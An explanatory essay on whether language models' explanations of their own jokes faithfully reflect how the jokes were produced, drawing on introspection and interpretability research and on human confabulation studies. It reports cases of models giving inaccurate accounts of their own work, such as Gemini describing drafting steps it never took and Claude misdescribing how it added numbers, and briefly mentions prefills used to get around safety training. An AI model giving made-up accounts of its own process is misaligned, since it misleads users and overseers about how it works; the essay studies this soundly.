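# Does a language model's explanation of its own joke reflect how it produced the joke?

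## What a joke explanation claims, and what would make it faithful

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue text. Chatbots built on these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, tell jokes on request and explain jokes, including their own. When a model explains its own joke, it may describe how it came to write the joke or only describe the joke itself. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model produced its output, and they have studied faithfulness mostly on tasks unrelated to comedy.

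In early 2023 Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked ChatGPT for a joke about a thousand times. The one it told most often was this:

> Why did the scarecrow win an award? Because he was outstanding in his field.

The question is the set-up, which creates an expectation, and the answer is the punchline, which overturns it. Jentzsch and Kersting then gave ChatGPT its 25 most frequent jokes, each in a fresh conversation, and asked why each one was funny. They judged 23 of the 25 answers accurate. For a joke about a maths book that was sad because it had too many problems, ChatGPT answered that the joke was a play on words, since "problems" can mean exercises or troubles, and that a book with feelings adds to the humour. A similar explanation of the scarecrow joke would be roughly that it is a play on words, because "outstanding in his field" praises someone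 who excels in a profession and also literally describes a scarecrow, who spends his days out standing in a field.

A self-explanation is a model's account of something it wrote. It is post-hoc if it comes after the thing it explains, as it does here.

### How a model writes a joke

A model writes one token at a time, each a word or piece of a word. At each step it processes all the text so far, including the user's request, and computes a long series of numbers, its internal state at that point. From these it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats on the longer text until the sampling procedure draws a token that marks the end.

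If c is the request and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the joke, the probability of the whole joke is a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each token depends only on the request and earlier tokens, so a joke does not depend on an explanation the model writes after it.

The draw can be more or less random. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe the setting that controls this, the sampling temperature. In the usual form, the model gives each token i a score zᵢ, and the temperature T turns the scores into probabilities:

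pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the text so far is "Because he was" and only three tokens can come next, with invented scores of 4 for "outstanding", 2 for "a" and 1 for "very". The probability of "outstanding" is about 84% at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 63% at 2.

So chance partly determines which joke the model tells. With a different random draw at an early word, the same request might have produced ChatGPT's joke about the tomato that turned red because it saw the salad dressing. Part of the reason the model told the scarecrow joke instead may be how that draw turned out, which no account of double meanings can explain.

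When the model writes "scarecrow", its internal state may or may not already represent the word "field". It samples one token at a time in either case, so we can't infer from that how far ahead its internal states represent the text.

### Two questions in one "why"

A child who tells the scarecrow joke can explain that it is funny because a "field" is both a profession and a piece of farmland. If asked why she told it, she may say that she heard it at school. Both answers can be true, but they rest on different evidence, and a stranger could give the first one just as well as she can.

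When people ask a language model "Why?" about a joke, they combine the same two questions. They may be asking why the joke is funny, which is about the text and its listeners, or why the model wrote it, which is about a process. The wording of the request largely determines which question they are asking. Jentzsch and Kersting asked about the text when they asked why each joke was funny. Comșa and Shanahan asked about the process when they had Gemini, Google's model, write a short poem about elephants and then describe how it wrote the poem.

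As an answer to the question about the text, "field has two meanings" is true, but it implies nothing about how the model works. It becomes a claim about the process, which could be false, only when the model offers it, or a reader takes it, as the reason the model wrote "field".

An explanation of why a joke is funny is easy to confuse with an account of how the model produced it. *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), a survey of research on computer humour, introduces joke explanation with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's remark that "if it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand". The survey adds that explanations offer valuable insight into the inner workings of models that are otherwise nearly opaque. A good explanation of an unfamiliar joke is evidence that a model can analyse jokes. But it is much weaker evidence about how the model produced any particular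 joke, since the model can give the same analysis of a joke that a user has typed in. Jentzsch and Kersting tested ChatGPT's explanations this way, in fresh conversations that contained the joke but no record of ChatGPT writing it.

The two questions can have opposite answers. Loakman and colleagues observe that training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text it sees, whereas a joke has to violate an expectation, so training works against humour. This conflict disappears for a joke that is common online. A model that has seen the scarecrow joke many times in training will very likely rate "outstanding" as the most probable word after "Because he was". The model then writes the ending because it is predictable from the set-up, even though a listener finds it funny because it is unexpected.

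### What a joke explanation normally contains

Most explanations of jokes, by people and by models, follow the incongruity account of humour, which holds that people find something funny when it conflicts with an expectation or an established pattern of thought. Rival accounts include relief theory, which traces laughter to the release of psychological energy, and superiority theory, which traces it to feeling superior to someone else. Loakman and colleagues note that neither is easy to put into linguistic or computational terms, which is one reason researchers who build joke systems mostly work with incongruity.

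The linguist Victor Raskin developed a version of the idea that suits puns. In *Semantic mechanisms of humor*, Raskin (1979) argued that the tools linguists use for meaning, such as presuppositions, truth conditions and implicatures, can also account for humour. In the theory he later developed, the text of a joke must fit, fully or in part, two different "scripts", which are chunks of everyday knowledge that certain words call up. The two scripts must also be opposed in some way, for instance as real and unreal or as normal and abnormal.

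One script in the scarecrow joke is professional success, which "award" suggests. In that script, "outstanding" means excellent and "field" means a line of work. The other script is a farm, which "scarecrow" suggests, and there the same sounds mean that he was out, standing, in a piece of land. The joke mixes two kinds of pun. "Field" is a homographic pun, one spelling with two meanings, while "outstanding" and "out standing" sound alike but are written differently. A full explanation would name the phrase, give both readings, and connect each reading to the word in the set-up that supports it. Loakman and colleagues report from earlier experiments that some models fail to notice that a text is a pun, some name the wrong second meaning, and some list both meanings without connecting them to the joke.

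Raskin's two conditions are not a definition that a program could apply. *Oppositions, overlaps, and ontologies* (2019) argues that script opposition and script overlap both lack adequate definitions, and that the two together are not enough to identify a text as a joke. People therefore have to judge whether an explanation gets a joke right, and they may disagree about odd or failed jokes, though there is little room for doubt about the scarecrow joke. In either case they judge from the text and general knowledge, and need no information about the model.

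### Faithful and plausible

Most researchers start from Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) definition of faithfulness, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) adopt in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. Under this definition, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". For a joke, the prediction is the model's output, so a faithful explanation names what actually led the model to write the joke. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

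*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a sensible explanation that leaves out what changed the model's answer. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model gave "maybe" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave "yes" a probability of 93.8%. Its new explanation was that the man is sweeping the ground, which implies he is outdoors, with no mention of the word "greyish".

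*Mind the Gap* found a similar problem in models of between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. On three classification tasks, the models' explanations of their own earlier output largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully or accurately follow the models' decision process. This result applies only partly to jokes, because a joke involves many choices and has no correct answer to compare it with. In classification, the model picks from a short list of labels, and a researcher can change one input word and see whether the label changes.

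On this definition, faithfulness comes in degrees, because an explanation can name one cause and miss another, and it can also include factors that played no part. Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model could pass an earlier test of faithfulness by repeating its whole input as the explanation, since the input would contain whatever had mattered. Similarly, an explanation of the scarecrow joke could list the double meaning, the idea of a straw man winning a prize, the question-and-answer form, the farm setting and the joke's popularity. That list would probably include the true cause, but a reader couldn't tell which item it was.

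A plausible explanation can sometimes be faithful too. In their 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues suggest that if a problem has one natural solution and the model is good at it, the account a person would find convincing may also be the correct account of the model. This is reasonable for the questions they studied, but it helps little with the scarecrow joke, because there are at least two natural ways to arrive at it. A writer can start from the two meanings of "field" and look for someone who stands in one, or can remember the joke. A model that reproduces a joke from its training data, whole or nearly so, is recalling it, and nobody can tell from the finished text whether a joke was recalled or worked out.

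### Explanations before and after the joke

Siegel and colleagues (2024) also separated two properties that researchers had been calling "faithfulness". An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it matches the process that produced the output. It has causal faithfulness if it matches that process and the output also depended on the explanation.

Suppose a model writes some notes before writing a joke ("scarecrows stand in fields; a field is also a profession; make it about an award"). Text that a model writes before its answer is called written reasoning, or chain of thought. A researcher can test whether the joke depended on the notes by deleting or altering them and letting the model continue. If the model writes the same joke every time with altered notes, the joke did not depend on them.

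A post-hoc explanation cannot pass a test like this. As the product formula above shows, the model has already drawn every token of the joke by the time it writes "this is a play on words", so the explanation cannot influence the joke. It can still be explanatorily faithful, just as a driver's statement after an accident can be accurate without having caused the accident. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies only explanatory faithfulness, whether or not the explanation helped to produce the answer.

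A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning is inaccurate. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model may come to use words in its reasoning differently from the way people use them, so that the answer depends on the text but a human reader learns little from it. A simpler version of the problem could arise with jokes. A model might write in its notes that it will invent a joke about farm life, but the word "farm" might lead it to recall the scarecrow joke from memory. Without the notes it would have told another joke, so the joke does depend on them, even though they are wrong about the model inventing it.

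The definition of faithfulness doesn't specify how to check for a match. Mayne and colleagues make the same point about earlier work, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes, as a practical criterion, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. If the model wrote the scarecrow joke because "field" has two meanings, then it should try a different double meaning when asked for a scarecrow joke that avoids the word.

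### When an explanation counts as an introspective report

An explanation can match the process by luck. A model asked where its scarecrow joke came from might answer that it repeated a well-known joke. It might give this answer only because many articles in its training data describe chatbots doing so. If it did repeat one, the answer is true, but it would have given the same answer if it had worked out the pun from scratch.

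Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection excludes answers of this kind. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The causal link runs from the internal state or mechanism to the explanation, whereas in causal faithfulness it runs from the explanation to the output. Explanatory faithfulness requires only that the description be accurate, without a causal link in either direction.

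The elephant poem illustrates the second condition. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed its poem with a six-step account of how it had written it, from brainstorming to revision. The steps included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing before it replied. They also included choosing a simple rhyme scheme in couplets. Comșa and Shanahan grant that this could correspond to something real, because the rhyme in the first two lines became part of the text from which the model produced the later ones. They still decline to call the account introspective. They think its most likely source, by far, is imitation of the many human writers who have described their creative process, with no relevant link to what went on inside Gemini. The argument applies almost as well to jokes, since people have explained a great many puns in print.

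Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection is broad. In a second case, they told Gemini 1.0 Pro that it had a sampling temperature and asked whether it was high or low. When the temperature was set low, the model answered that it was relatively low, citing its consistent and unadventurous recent replies. They accept this as a minimal example of introspection, although the temperature influenced the answer through text that anyone could have read. By the same standard, a model's report would be introspective if it looked back at its scarecrow joke, recognised it as an old one and correctly reported that it had probably recalled it. A stricter standard is privileged access, the ability to know something about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence could not know as well. Whether a model could meet this standard depends partly on how much of its earlier internal states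 it can still read when it writes the explanation.

### Right about the joke, right about the process

An explanation can be right or wrong about the joke and, independently, right or wrong about the process that produced it. Jentzsch and Kersting's collection has a joke for each of the four combinations. They couldn't inspect ChatGPT's internals, so the verdicts below on the process are conditional. In their experiments ChatGPT was answering a question about humour, but the table treats each explanation as if it were the model's stated reason for writing the joke.

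| | Right about the process | Wrong about the process |
|---|---|---|
| **Right about the joke** | A physics student leaves a lab partner because there was "no chemistry". Explanation: this adapts an older joke about two teachers, and "chemistry" is both a science and an attraction. True as a report if the model did adapt the older joke. | The scarecrow is "outstanding in his field". Explanation: the model chose "field" because it means a profession and a piece of land. False as a report if the model recalled the joke whole. |
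| **Wrong about the joke** | A cookie goes to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized". Explanation: this is a pun on "categorized". No listener would find that pun, but the report is true if the model did build the word from "categorized". | A chicken crosses the playground "to get to the other slide". Explanation: "slide" also means a slide in baseball. The joke really plays on "the other side", and the report is false if the model got the line by recalling or altering the joke about the road. |

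ChatGPT gave the explanations of the cookie, the chicken and the slide, which are shortened here. Those of the physics student and the scarecrow are illustrations, though Jentzsch and Kersting think the physics joke most likely came from an older one about a physics teacher and a biology teacher.

The cookie joke is the strangest of the four. Jentzsch and Kersting call ChatGPT's explanation of it fictional but convincing-sounding, and it doesn't show why anyone would laugh. But it could still be true of how ChatGPT made the joke, just as people can truthfully explain what they had in mind when they made a pun that nobody gets. If ChatGPT arrived at "a-cookie-dized" by forcing "cookie" into "categorized", its explanation was correct about where the word came from. Nothing in the experiment shows that this happened, and ChatGPT gave the explanation in a separate conversation, so even a correct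 one would have been a reconstruction.

A panel of human judges would pass the scarecrow explanation and mark down the cookie explanation. If the guesses about how each joke was produced are right, though, only the cookie explanation is faithful. One model could work out the scarecrow joke from the two meanings of "field", another could recall it word for word, and both could then give identical explanations. Only the first model's explanation would be faithful, and even better judges could not tell from the text which model wrote it.

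## The view that the explanation is a reading of the finished joke

On the sceptical view, those two models would give the same explanation because they would produce it in the same way. Each would process the words of the scarecrow joke and write what people usually write about that kind of pun. How a model wrote the joke would affect the explanation only by determining which words it has to explain.

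In Jentzsch and Kersting's experiment, ChatGPT explained most of its jokes well without any record of having told them, which makes this view plausible.

A model can learn to do this from its training data. People explain puns to children and language learners, analyze jokes in forums and textbooks, and describe how they write. Comșa and Shanahan point out that models are very good at reproducing learned patterns in new contexts. So a model can explain a joke the way a teacher would, or describe writing one the way a comedian would, without using any information about how it wrote the joke.

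Training also does little to make a model explain its jokes any other way. The model is first trained to predict text, and the most likely words after "I came up with this joke by" are the ones a human writer would have put there. Companies then train chatbots further on people's ratings of their replies. The raters see only the joke and the explanation, so a convincing but false explanation can score as high as a true one.

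Chatbots will even account for things that never happened. *beyond bullshit*, which discusses chatbots' apologies, quotes a conversation in which a user told Microsoft's Copilot that it had answered a question wrongly "the other day" and that the mistake had cost $130. Copilot had given no such answer, but it replied that it was really sorry and asked what the topic had been. In *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, the user tells ChatGPT that a month earlier it had urged a start-up to hire a giraffe as chief executive. The post criticizes people, including journalists, who ask a chatbot why it did something and take the answer seriously.

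Copilot apologized for a bad answer it never gave, so the apology can't reflect how it produced one. The apology is weaker evidence about a model that has just written a joke and still has the text in the conversation.

### The elephant poem

Comșa and Shanahan's elephant poem is closer to that situation. They used a single prompt to get both the poem and a description of its creative process from Gemini 1.5 Pro in one reply. They did this partly because any model can continue another model's conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. A sceptic could use the same fact to argue that the explanation is a reading of the finished joke, since a model that explains another model's joke as its own is plainly working from the text.

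The poem had six lines and began "Gentle giants, grey and grand, / Across the savanna, slow they stand." Gemini claimed to have chosen the rhyme scheme, "jotted down words and phrases", pictured the herd on the savanna, and read the poem aloud. It also claimed to have included the trumpeting for its sound and chosen wisdom and strength as a theme.

Gemini wrote nothing before the poem, so the notes are as fictional as the reading aloud. The claim about reading aloud is plainly false, and Comșa and Shanahan take that as a reason to distrust the rest of the account. They call the account mimicry and think it is best understood as role play, with the model playing a poet discussing a poem.

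They interpret some of the other steps Gemini described as charitably as they interpret the rhyme scheme. "Thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might correspond to internal states that represent those characteristics. Even the claim that it revised the poem could be true of a model that writes out its reasoning before it replies, though this version of Gemini did not.

They concede that the first lines helped to shape the later ones in the rhyme scheme, and the same applies to jokes. Once a model has written "scarecrow", that word is part of the text from which it produces "field". An explanation that connects the two words may therefore identify something that influenced the writing, but anyone who reads the joke can make the same connection.

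Gemini's account as a whole fits this pattern. Its clearly true claims, such as those about the rhyme scheme and the line about trumpeting, can be checked against the poem. Its claims that go beyond the poem are either false, like the notes and the reading aloud, or too vague to test, like picturing the herd. A model working only from the finished poem and from what poets say about their work would produce a similar account.

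Comșa and Shanahan print two further samples, which they attribute to the older Gemini 1.0. Both poems open with the same two lines as the first, apart from the spelling "gray". Yet one account describes a few rounds of revision involving the words "massive" and "grand", and the other describes weighing alternatives to "gentle giants" before keeping the phrase. This deliberation is hard to believe when the couplet keeps coming out the same. Still, a model gives some probability to other words at every step, so a generous reader could find some truth in "considered alternatives" too.

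This argument is about what is likely. Comșa and Shanahan did not examine Gemini's internal states, and they accept that a model able to imitate introspection might also be capable of the real thing. To show that an explanation is wrong about how the model produced a joke, researchers would need separate evidence about that process.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic obtained such evidence for a simple sum. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024. They built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million features, which are patterns in the internal states that often represent one recognisable concept, such as a number ending in 6. They used it to diagram which features strengthened which others as the model produced a given output.

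For 36 + 59, the diagram has two paths that run side by side:

- **The rough size of the answer.** A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That in turn feeds a feature for a sum near 92.
- **The exact last digit.** A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This works like a remembered entry in the addition table, and it feeds a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

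The two paths then combine. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

There is good evidence that the addition-table feature helps determine the model's answers. It was also active when the model predicted, from a list of citations, that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

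Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9, which is the method schools teach. The model might have used that method in this conversation, so the researchers traced the "95" there as well and found the same set of features as before.

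The reply gives a correct way to add 36 and 59, just as "field has two meanings" correctly explains why the scarecrow joke works. But it mostly misdescribes what the model did. The reply describes carrying a 1 and adding the tens, whereas the model estimated the size of the whole sum. The two match on the last digit, which the model did get by combining a 6 with a 9.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch comes from training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training data. It learns to add as training adjusts its internal workings until they produce the right answers, and nothing makes its explanation match its method. By the same reasoning, a model learns to explain puns from explanations of puns, but learns to write them by predicting the text of jokes.

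The finding itself applies less easily to jokes. The model answered in one word, so none of its working, including the estimate of 92, appeared in the text. A joke is longer, and the model can still read the set-up when it explains the punchline, so some of what shaped the joke is visible to it.

This example also covers only one sum and one explanation from one model. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present, which they call existence proofs, come from those successes. One such case is enough to refute the claim that a model's explanations always match its workings, but it doesn't show how often they don't. The same study found evidence that Claude sometimes chooses a rhyme word before writing the line that leads up to it, so a model's claim that it had its ending ready in advance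 could sometimes be true.

### People also misreport their reasons

Psychologists found something similar in people decades earlier. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked directly about position, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

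Another of their studies is closer to joke writing, because it concerns why a particular word came to mind. In it, 81 students memorised word pairs, including "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pair was meant to make them think of "Tide". Eight such cues doubled, on average, the share of students who gave the expected word, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

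Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they had tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea had come with images of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the real one, and all of them credited the useless one.

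According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly cause such responses, often using "a pool of culturally supplied explanations". A language model's training data are close to a literal version of that pool.

Supporters of this view point out that outsiders explain people's judgments much as those people do themselves. In one experiment, participants read a job applicant's file, rated her in four ways, and then reported how far certain facts, such as a spilled cup of coffee, had influenced each rating. Observers who had not read the file guessed how such facts would influence them. The two groups' average answers correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were almost perfectly right about what affected ratings of the applicant's intelligence, but on the other three ratings, the participants' reports had little or no relation to the true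 effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is not evidence of introspection if an observer can do equally well. The result is disputed, because critics later reanalysed the experiment and found evidence that the participants did have some access to their own thinking.

Comparisons between groups cannot show that any particular person is wrong about their own reasons. Some of the students may have said "Tide" because of their mothers. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had not chosen and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps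 at once, and no more than 26% when the researchers counted every form of detection.

They explained the choices they had not made with as much confidence and detail as the ones they had. Some gave reasons that applied only to the photograph they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought nobody was continuing. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a dissertation from Lund University, describes the same effect in supermarket shoppers who tasted two jams or two teas and then explained their preference while sampling the one they had turned down. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches.

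A participant who praises the dark hair is describing the photograph in hand, much as a sceptic thinks a model describes the joke on the page. But other participants gave reasons that fitted only their original choice. Some cited a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn, so they were still drawing on something from the real decision. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people also use their memory of their own actions. Participants confidently rejected a face they had wanted when they had made the wrong movement to reach it.

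### From people to models

The fact that people make up their reasons is weak evidence that models do the same, even though models learn from what people write, because people and models have different information available when they explain themselves. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that something that influences a person's judgement can fail to reach memory, or may be forgotten later. A model that explains its joke still has every word of the request and the joke, and it may also be able to use internal states from when it wrote the joke.

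Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person knows privately what she was paying attention to and what she intended, and that this sometimes makes her a better judge of her own reasons than an observer. Someone who tells the scarecrow joke may remember that she was trying to think of a joke about farms. We cannot learn from studies of people whether a model has comparable knowledge of itself.

The human evidence also gives the sceptic less support than the argument needs. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They admit that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies don't show people could never be accurate. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings study tested the wrong thing, because the shoppers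 were ignorant of what caused their decision, whereas introspection concerns the deciding itself. Even if that is right, it gives little reason to trust joke explanations, which are faithful only if they name what caused the joke.

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report the causes of their behavior accurately when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, and few other plausible causes compete with it. If models work the same way, a model that built a pun from a word's two meanings would usually explain it faithfully, because the real cause is also the one anybody would guess. A model that recalled the pun instead of building it would tend to give the same explanation, which would be wrong about how it produced the joke.

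Their experimental designs transfer to jokes more easily than their results do. A researcher could mention a scarecrow early in a conversation, check whether this makes jokes about fields more common later, and see whether the model ever cites the earlier mention when explaining them.

### What the sceptic still has to show

An explanation of a joke obviously depends on the writing in one way, since a different joke would get a different explanation. The sceptic's claim is that it depends on the writing in no other way. Let c be the request, J the text of the joke and E the explanation, and let m be the way the model arrived at the joke, such as recalling it or working it out. The claim is then that, for any two ways m and m′ of arriving at the same joke,

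P(E | c, J, m) = P(E | c, J, m′)

Asking a model to explain the same joke many times cannot show whether the explanation depends on how the model produced the joke or only on the joke's words. The same model normally computes the same internal states for the same words, so repeating the question does not vary those states. A researcher would have to change the process while keeping the words the same, for example by steering, which means adding or removing a feature inside the model as it runs. The explanation would also have to change in a way that fits the new process, because a random disturbance could change the explanation just by garbling it.

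The addition study does not support a claim this strong, because Lindsey and colleagues traced the causes of the answer "95" but not of the words in the explanation. The model's statement that it had added 6 and 9 would have read the same whether the words came entirely from schoolbook examples or also drew on the feature that had combined a 6 with a 9 shortly before.

A sceptic can answer that the burden of proof is on the other side. Nisbett and Wilson cite the psychologist Daryl Bem's argument that if people's reports about themselves are no different from observers' reports, we need not suppose that people have private knowledge of themselves. This is a good reason to start from the sceptical view of joke explanations. It would no longer be persuasive if a model's explanation contained something true about how the joke was written that a reader of the joke could not have supplied. People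 gave an explanation of this kind when they held a photograph of a solemn woman and said they had chosen her for her smile.

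## The views that it can report the process, and that it need not

One reply to the sceptic is that a model's explanation may be partly faithful. A model that wrote the scarecrow joke might invent a brainstorming session and still be right that it chose "field" for its two meanings. Lindsey (2026), also the first author of the addition study, takes a similar position on self-reports in general. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models often make up claims about their internal states, but argues that they can still report some of them accurately. A model can do this for a joke only if it still has access to some information from the writing when the user asks about it.

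### What the model can still read

Chatbots such as ChatGPT are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. The internal state at a token starts out representing little more than which word it is, and each layer adds to it. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

For this step, the model multiplies the internal state at every token by fixed matrices to produce two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The value is the information on offer to later tokens, and the key helps determine which of them will take it. The current token has a third list, the query, which the model compares with every key so far:

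aₜⱼ = exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d), with the sum over all tokens i up to t

Here aₜⱼ is the share of token t's attention that goes to token j, and d is the length of the lists. The model then adds up the values in those proportions. Suppose it has begun an explanation with "This is a play on the word", and only three tokens of the joke matter, "field", "award" and "he", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. It will take 67% of the information from "field", 24% from "award" and 9% from "he". A real model makes many such comparisons in every layer.

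So when a model explains its joke, it can use its internal states at every token of the request and the joke, as well as the words themselves. These include the states at "his", where the model calculated that "field" was likely to come next.

Those states have not changed since the model wrote the joke. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the state at each token depends only on the text up to that token, so a later question cannot alter it. Chat systems usually store the keys and values to save time, but they could delete them and recompute them from the same text.

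Researchers disagree about whether the two methods give exactly the same output. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, had six small models write 30 tokens each way, always taking the most probable token, and got identical text. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, gave school maths problems to three other models and got different text every time. They traced the difference to rounding. The two methods add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits when a computer stores them in 16 bits. The differences in wording disappeared with 32 bits.

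The proof by Qasim and colleagues assumes that the order of operations stays the same, so the two results are compatible. Chodavarapu and Xu also point out that a rounding error changes a word only when two candidates are almost tied. Such an error might change the phrasing of an explanation, but the model would have essentially the same information about its joke.

It also follows that the model's states don't record whether it wrote a joke. A user can put the scarecrow joke into the model's reply as a prefill, which is text that someone else supplies as if the model had written it. If the request and the joke are the same, the states will be the same as if the model had generated every word itself. The states can contain information about how likely the model was to produce each word, so it could deny writing a bizarre prefill, but it could not tell a prefilled scarecrow joke from its own.

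Lindsey describes two ways a model could judge whether it meant to write a word. It could recompute from the text what it would have written, or it could use the prediction it had already computed at that point. His experiments suggest that some Claude models use the earlier prediction, though he thinks a model could also do something in between.

### What the model cannot read

In a standard transformer, a state at one layer can affect later tokens only at higher layers, because information never moves back down. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, tested how much this limits a model on programs of 100 simple statements that kept changing the values of three variables. Each change pushed a value one layer higher, until no layers were left. A standard transformer with four layers scored 33.7%, and one with eight scored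 47.4%. A redesigned model that could feed high-level states back to the bottom scored 99.1%.

A joke requires the model to keep track of far less, but the same limit applies when the model explains it afterwards. If the decision to write "field" formed in a late layer, only the few layers after it can turn that state into an explanation. The model can feed only the words it has written back into the first layer.

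The model cannot later access its last state, the output of the top layer, because there is no higher layer to read it. The model calculates its word probabilities from that state, so if it gave "outstanding" a probability of 84%, it cannot retrieve that figure later, although the layers just below the top may hold something close to it.

The random draw happens outside these layers and leaves behind only the chosen word. The model also has no direct access to the temperature used in the draw. When Comșa and Shanahan set Gemini's temperature high and asked about it, the model answered in garbled English that it did not directly have such a setting.

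Deleting text can also remove the states that depended on it. Suppose a model writes notes about farms and double meanings, then the joke, and the chat system removes the notes before the user asks about the joke. If the system then reprocesses the remaining text, the states over the joke will differ from those that produced it, even if the user sees the same conversation.

In some models, most layers can also look back only a limited distance. According to Qasim and colleagues, this is true of 29 of the 34 layers in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. This limit makes little difference if the user asks about a one-line joke straight away, but it could matter if the question comes much later in a long conversation.

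The table compares four situations in which someone might ask why the model wrote the scarecrow joke.

| Situation | Text the model has | Internal states over the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, nothing removed | The request, any notes and the joke | The same as during writing, apart from rounding |
| Same conversation, notes removed and the rest processed again | The request and the joke | Different, because the notes no longer contribute |
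| Joke pasted into a new conversation | The joke and the new question | Different, because other text comes before the joke |
| Joke given to another model | The joke and the new question | Those of a different network |

If the user had asked for a joke about farms, that request would be a large part of why the joke has a scarecrow in it. A model that sees the joke in a new conversation doesn't have the request. In Jentzsch and Kersting's experiment, ChatGPT also saw the jokes in new conversations, without the original requests.

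### Access is not use

A model may have access to a relevant state and never use it. Some of the prompts in *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) included an argument, credited to a writer called Janus, that transformers can in principle introspect on their earlier states. The argument uses the number of routes by which information can travel across m tokens and up n layers. This is C(m + n, n), the number of ways to order the steps, which is 184,756 for ten tokens and ten layers. The argument is a good reply to the claim that the architecture rules out introspection, but it doesn't show that a model sends anything useful along these routes.

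The sceptic points out that training does little to teach a model to use the internal states that produced a joke when explaining it. The model can predict the usual explanation of "outstanding in his field" from the joke's text alone, so its states at the word "his" would add little.

Lindsey suggests why a model might still learn to consult some of its earlier states. Keeping track of whether the text matches its predictions helps it predict what comes next. It could also help a chatbot detect prefills, which people use to get around its safety training. These would be reasons for a model to consult its record of which words it predicted, but not necessarily information about how it put a pun together.

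Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested directly whether an open model uses its earlier internal states when it answers questions. They changed those states while keeping the text fixed and found that the model's later answers could change, although the questions were not about jokes.

### When rereading gives the right answer

A model might also explain its joke correctly without using any information about how it produced the joke. Imagine a cook who tastes a soup from her freezer that she has forgotten making, and says she must have added the lemon because the soup was too rich. She is probably right, because she is judging the soup with the same palate that led her to add the lemon.

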